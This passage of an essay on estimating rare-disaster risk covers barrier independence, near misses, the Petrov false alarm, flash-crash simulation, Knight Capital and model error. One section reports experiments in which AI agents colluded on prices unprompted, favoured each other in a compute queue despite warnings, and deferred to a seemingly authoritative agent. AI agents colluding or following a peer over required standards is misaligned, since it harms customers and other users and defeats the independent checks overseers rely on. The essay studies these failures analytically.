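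In ten years there are 200 of these runaways. The limits stop 180, the automatic shutdown stops 19, and operators stop one. In drills, operators fail 1 time in 50. If the barriers fail independently, then

chance of disaster per runaway = 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/10,000

At 20 runaways a year, this means about one disaster every 500 years. An analyst who knew only that ten years had passed without a disaster could rule out only rates above 0.3 a year, or about one disaster every three years.

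Most of the improvement depends on the drills. Real runaways have tested the fixed limits 200 times and the automatic shutdown 20 times, but the operators only once. The operators' single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, which would mean the disaster happens about once every ten years. The last barrier before disaster usually has the fewest real tests, because the earlier barriers stop most failures.

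Drills may also be easier than emergencies. Bier and Yi (1995) criticise earlier precursor methods for assuming that successive safeguards fail independently. They point out that a safety system may fail at a different rate in an accident than in tests. The operators in the example might disconnect the agents calmly in a drill but hesitate in a real runaway when half the screens are blank.

| Assumption | Chance of disaster per runaway | Average wait |
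|---|---|---|
| Barriers fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | 500 years |
| Operators fail half the time once both automatic barriers have failed | 1 in 400 | 20 years |
| Independent failures, except that 1 runaway in 1,000 disables all three barriers | about 1 in 900 | 45 years |

The last row might describe a faulty update to an AI model that runs the agents, checks their limits and writes the summaries operators read. If 1 runaway in 1,000 were like this, a record of 200 runaways would still have an 82% chance of containing none.

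Precursors can reveal a less extreme dependence. Suppose the automatic shutdown fails 1 time in 20 in routine tests, but has failed in 8 of the 20 runaways that got past the fixed limits. Independent failures would almost never produce this pattern, so whatever defeats the limits probably affects the shutdown too. A list that records only how failures ended would not contain the pattern. Bier and Yi consider information about such dependence one of the greatest benefits of precursor analysis, and *An application of copulas to accident precursor analysis* (1998) develops a way to include it in an estimate.

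### Is a near miss good news or bad news?

In 1990, Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh studied how a near miss should change an estimate of accident risk. A near miss suggests that dangerous events start more often than people thought, which raises the estimate, but it also suggests that the barrier that stopped this one works, which lowers it.

How a near miss changes the estimated accident rate depends on what the analyst already knew. Suppose a plant has one barrier, which has passed 98 tests. With a flat prior, the estimated chance that it fails is 1 in 100. The analyst knows little about how often dangerous events occur, and her prior for their rate carries about as much weight as one past event. Compared with a period in which nothing happened, one near miss doubles her estimate of that rate but lowers the estimated chance that the barrier fails only to 1 in 101, so her estimate of the accident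 rate nearly doubles.

Now suppose that the danger is familiar, with a prior worth ten past events, but the barrier is new. One near miss raises the estimated frequency of dangerous events by only 10% but lowers the estimated chance that the barrier fails from 1/2 to 1/3, so the estimated accident rate falls by 27%.

Many sharp price moves in an established market resemble the second case when a new trading halt stops them. The first case is closer if agents in a new role start an unexpected runaway and a well-tested switch stops it. Supporters and critics of the reassuring argument can therefore both be right about what a near miss means if they have different kinds of near miss in mind.

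### Nuclear war by false alarm

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An analyst can estimate how often such alarms would lead to war by multiplying their frequency by the chance that leaders would believe one and launch.

In a 2013 study, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated the annual probability of accidental war between the United States and Russia. They combined public information about warning systems and past incidents with estimates of how leaders would respond, both in calm periods and in crises. Their 90% interval ran from about 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350.

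The upper end of the study's interval is higher than the record alone allows. Early-warning systems of this kind have existed for about 65 years without causing a war, so the rule of three puts the limit at about 4.6% a year. The interval is wide because nobody has ever launched in response to a false alarm, so the estimate for that step relies heavily on judgement, much as in the grid example. The study is more useful for comparing remedies, since it shows which steps contribute most to the risk and so where a better satellite or a longer decision time would help.

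### How people read near misses

People who live through a near miss rarely analyze it step by step, and experiments suggest that many treat it as a success. In a 2008 study by Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, participants read about a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned space mission. Some read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and others that a design flaw caused a problem which, by luck, did no harm. The manager made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated him about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

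In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or stop and wait. Everyone received the same estimate of the chance of serious damage. Some also learned that the rover had driven through earlier storms unharmed. Most of those who knew this chose to drive on, while most of the others chose to wait.

A few safe drives are some evidence of lower risk, so a participant who distrusted the official estimate could reasonably have lowered it a little. But if the chance of damage were 40% on each drive, three safe drives in a row would still happen more than a fifth of the time. Such a record does not justify a large revision, and it justifies none if the engineers had already accounted for the earlier drives.

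Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss on later risk-taking depends on how people interpret it. Their scenarios included an approaching hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks after a near miss they saw as a disaster that did not happen, but were more willing to protect themselves after one they saw as a disaster that almost happened.

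The flash crash of 2010 can be read as a sign of the market's resilience or of its vulnerability. Prices soon recovered, but buy orders had almost run out when a five-second trading halt stopped the fall. The experiments on near misses give some reason to expect that people who hear only about the recovery will be too relaxed.

They can also err in the opposite direction. AIHA's *interpreting near misses*, written for workplace safety professionals, describes two versions of the gambler's fallacy, in which a gambler thinks a number that has not come up all night is either due or not worth betting on. Safety professionals are prone to the first error and may believe that a run of near misses makes an accident overdue. If the events are independent and the risk is known, the run does not change the probability of an accident.

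A correct reading of near misses is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a voluntary system in which US pilots report dangerous incidents in return for partial protection from penalties. Its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had nearly lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which took no action until several accidents had happened.

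### Crashes in a simulator

Waiting for near misses is slow, so researchers also produce failures on purpose. In 2012, Mark Paddrik and colleagues simulated the futures market at the centre of the 2010 flash crash, using several types of trader that differed in how fast they traded and where they placed their orders. The simulation shared several statistical features with the real market and could reproduce something like the crash.

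Researchers can rerun a simulated market crash with a slower selling program or an earlier halt, which nobody can do with a real one. This makes simulation good evidence about mechanisms, but weaker evidence about frequency, because the researchers decide how often a large seller appears. Reproducing one famous crash is also a weak test of a simulation, since several mechanisms could produce the same price chart.

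Extreme crashes may be too rare to appear even in a long simulation. If one run in a million ends in a crash of the size that matters, there is a 99.4% chance that 6,000 ordinary runs will include none. Multilevel splitting addresses this problem by dividing the fall into stages.

1. The researcher sets six price levels, spaced so that about one run in ten that reaches a level goes on to the next.
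2. She starts 1,000 runs and saves the state of the market in the 100 or so that reach the highest of the six levels.
3. She starts 1,000 new runs from those saved states, and repeats the process at each lower level.
4. She multiplies the six success rates, each about 1/10, to get roughly 1 in a million.

This also takes 6,000 runs, but in ideal conditions the standard error is only about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need nearly 19 million runs to be as precise. The calculation is the same as in precursor analysis, except that the researcher can test the last step as often as she likes.

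The result is a precise estimate of how often large price falls occur in the simulation. If the simulated traders can't do what real ones would do in a panic, more runs will make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Researchers can check whether a simulator predicts the right number of small price falls each month, but as the earlier comparison of curves showed, agreement on small failures is weak evidence of agreement on large ones.

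### Experiments on groups of AI agents

With AI agents, researchers can put the actual systems into a simulated setting instead of modelling their behaviour. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of agents in 15 scenarios. They repeated each condition several times and used a measure of failure fixed in advance. Between conditions they changed only how the agents interacted, such as who could talk to whom or what an action cost, and not the agents' roles, instructions or objectives.

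In one scenario, agents that sold goods came to keep prices high without instructions to collude. In another, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time and could pay a fee to secure their place in the queue. Two of them could end up favouring each other while the rest waited. Warnings against collusion or unfairness often failed to stop such behaviour. Group discussions tended to move towards the majority's view even when the moderator initially opposed it.

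Huang and colleagues report that these failures were frequent across repeated trials, rather than rare or pathological. This is good evidence that the failures can happen, and the controlled comparisons help to show why. It does not say how often they happen in use, because

failures in use = how often the conditions arise × how often agents fail in those conditions

An experiment measures how often agents fail under particular conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in use. If agents fail in 30% of trials, but the conditions arise in 1 deployment in 10,000, then about 3 deployments in 100,000 will have the problem. If the conditions arise in half of all deployments, 15% will have it. Researchers also choose scenarios in which they expect to find something, so their average failure rate may be well above the rate in ordinary use. Collecting only glitches that ended well creates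 the opposite bias.

The experiments provide even less evidence about severity. The worst outcome in the contest for computing time is that some simulated jobs never finish, so a statistical fit to such outcomes cannot be extrapolated to blackouts or deaths.

They do bear directly on whether barriers are independent. Huang and colleagues found that when one agent appeared to have authority, later agents followed its view and abandoned plans that met the required standards. Suppose three agents check a plan in turn, and each alone would miss a serious error 10% of the time. If they judge independently, all three miss it 1 time in 1,000. If each of the later two simply copies the agent before it half the time, all three miss it about 1 time in 33. An operator who counted the checkers as three independent barriers would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 30.

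Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, discuss how much to trust such tests. They judge a test by its validity, which covers whether it measures what it claims to, gives consistent results and agrees with what happens outside the laboratory. Since scientists understand language models poorly, they doubt that any one method is enough and recommend combining simulations, data from real use, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to cause failures. They also recommend testing in stages, each exposing the organisation to a little more possible harm.

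Staged testing can supply the missing factor, because agents in limited real use meet conditions that no researcher chose. But the early stages limit the harm a failure can do, so they reveal more about how often failures start than about how bad they could become. Reid and colleagues leave severity out of their analysis because it depends on where an organisation uses the agents, and they consider only agents that a single organisation controls. In a flash crash, the programs belong to competing firms, so no single operator can test them together.

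### Ceilings argued from mechanism

A mechanism that limits damage can establish a ceiling on severity, which past failures cannot do. If an agent can spend only the $10 million in its account and cannot borrow, its purchases cannot cost the owner more than $10 million. This limit follows from those premises, whether the agent is newly installed or has already had fifty harmless failures. The record matters only as a test of whether the premises hold.

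Those premises can be false without anyone noticing. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. One account involved had a $2 million limit, but according to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm had not connected that limit to any automatic control. Knight built up positions worth several billion dollars and lost more than $460 million. An analyst who relied on the limit would have underestimated the possible loss by a factor of more than 200.

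A ceiling can also hold for one party's losses without limiting the losses of others. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows enough to hold $1 billion in shares. If the shares fall by 30%, the fund can lose only its $100 million, but its lenders lose another $200 million and may have to sell other assets to cover it. The gap between the capped loss and the total loss may be much larger for an agent that controls equipment, because a program with no money can still cause damage by opening the wrong valve.

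Trading halts limit losses only if they trigger in time, cover every trading venue, and calm investors instead of frightening them. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and regulators withdrew the rule that evening. The five-second halt of 2010 worked far better, but neither case shows how a pause would affect a hospital or a power grid, where stopping the system may cause harm.

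The argument from mechanism is strongest when the limit is physical or very simple. For example, an agent with no connection to a chemical plant cannot open its valves, however badly it behaves, unless it gains access through another system or person. Engineers can look for such routes and close them without knowing any tail exponent.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Corcoran gives an example of what a careful analysis can omit. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water. Before the accident, he writes, few if any reactor engineers would have believed that operators could make those mistakes. Yet operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistakes in 1977, when the reactor was running at low power, and had recovered before serious damage occurred.

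Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were concerned with very small risk estimates, such as those in arguments that a particle collider could not destroy the Earth. Such an estimate is the risk if the argument is sound. The full risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

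When the estimate is tiny, the second term can easily be larger than the first. In the grid example, assuming independent barriers gave a disaster rate of 0.002 a year. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is flawed and the true rate is 0.1 a year. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.012 a year, which is six times the model's figure. If better training made operators ten times as reliable, the model's figure would fall to 0.0002, but the overall rate would fall by only 14%. Checking the model for shared causes of failure would do more good than improving one of the barriers.

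The formula doesn't supply the rate to use if the model is flawed, and someone who picks a high enough rate can make almost anything look dangerous. Ten years without a disaster limit that choice, because they rule out rates above about 0.3 a year whether or not the model is right. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the second term can then be at most about 0.03. That is a much weaker assurance than one disaster in 500 years, but it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of every way the grid could fail.
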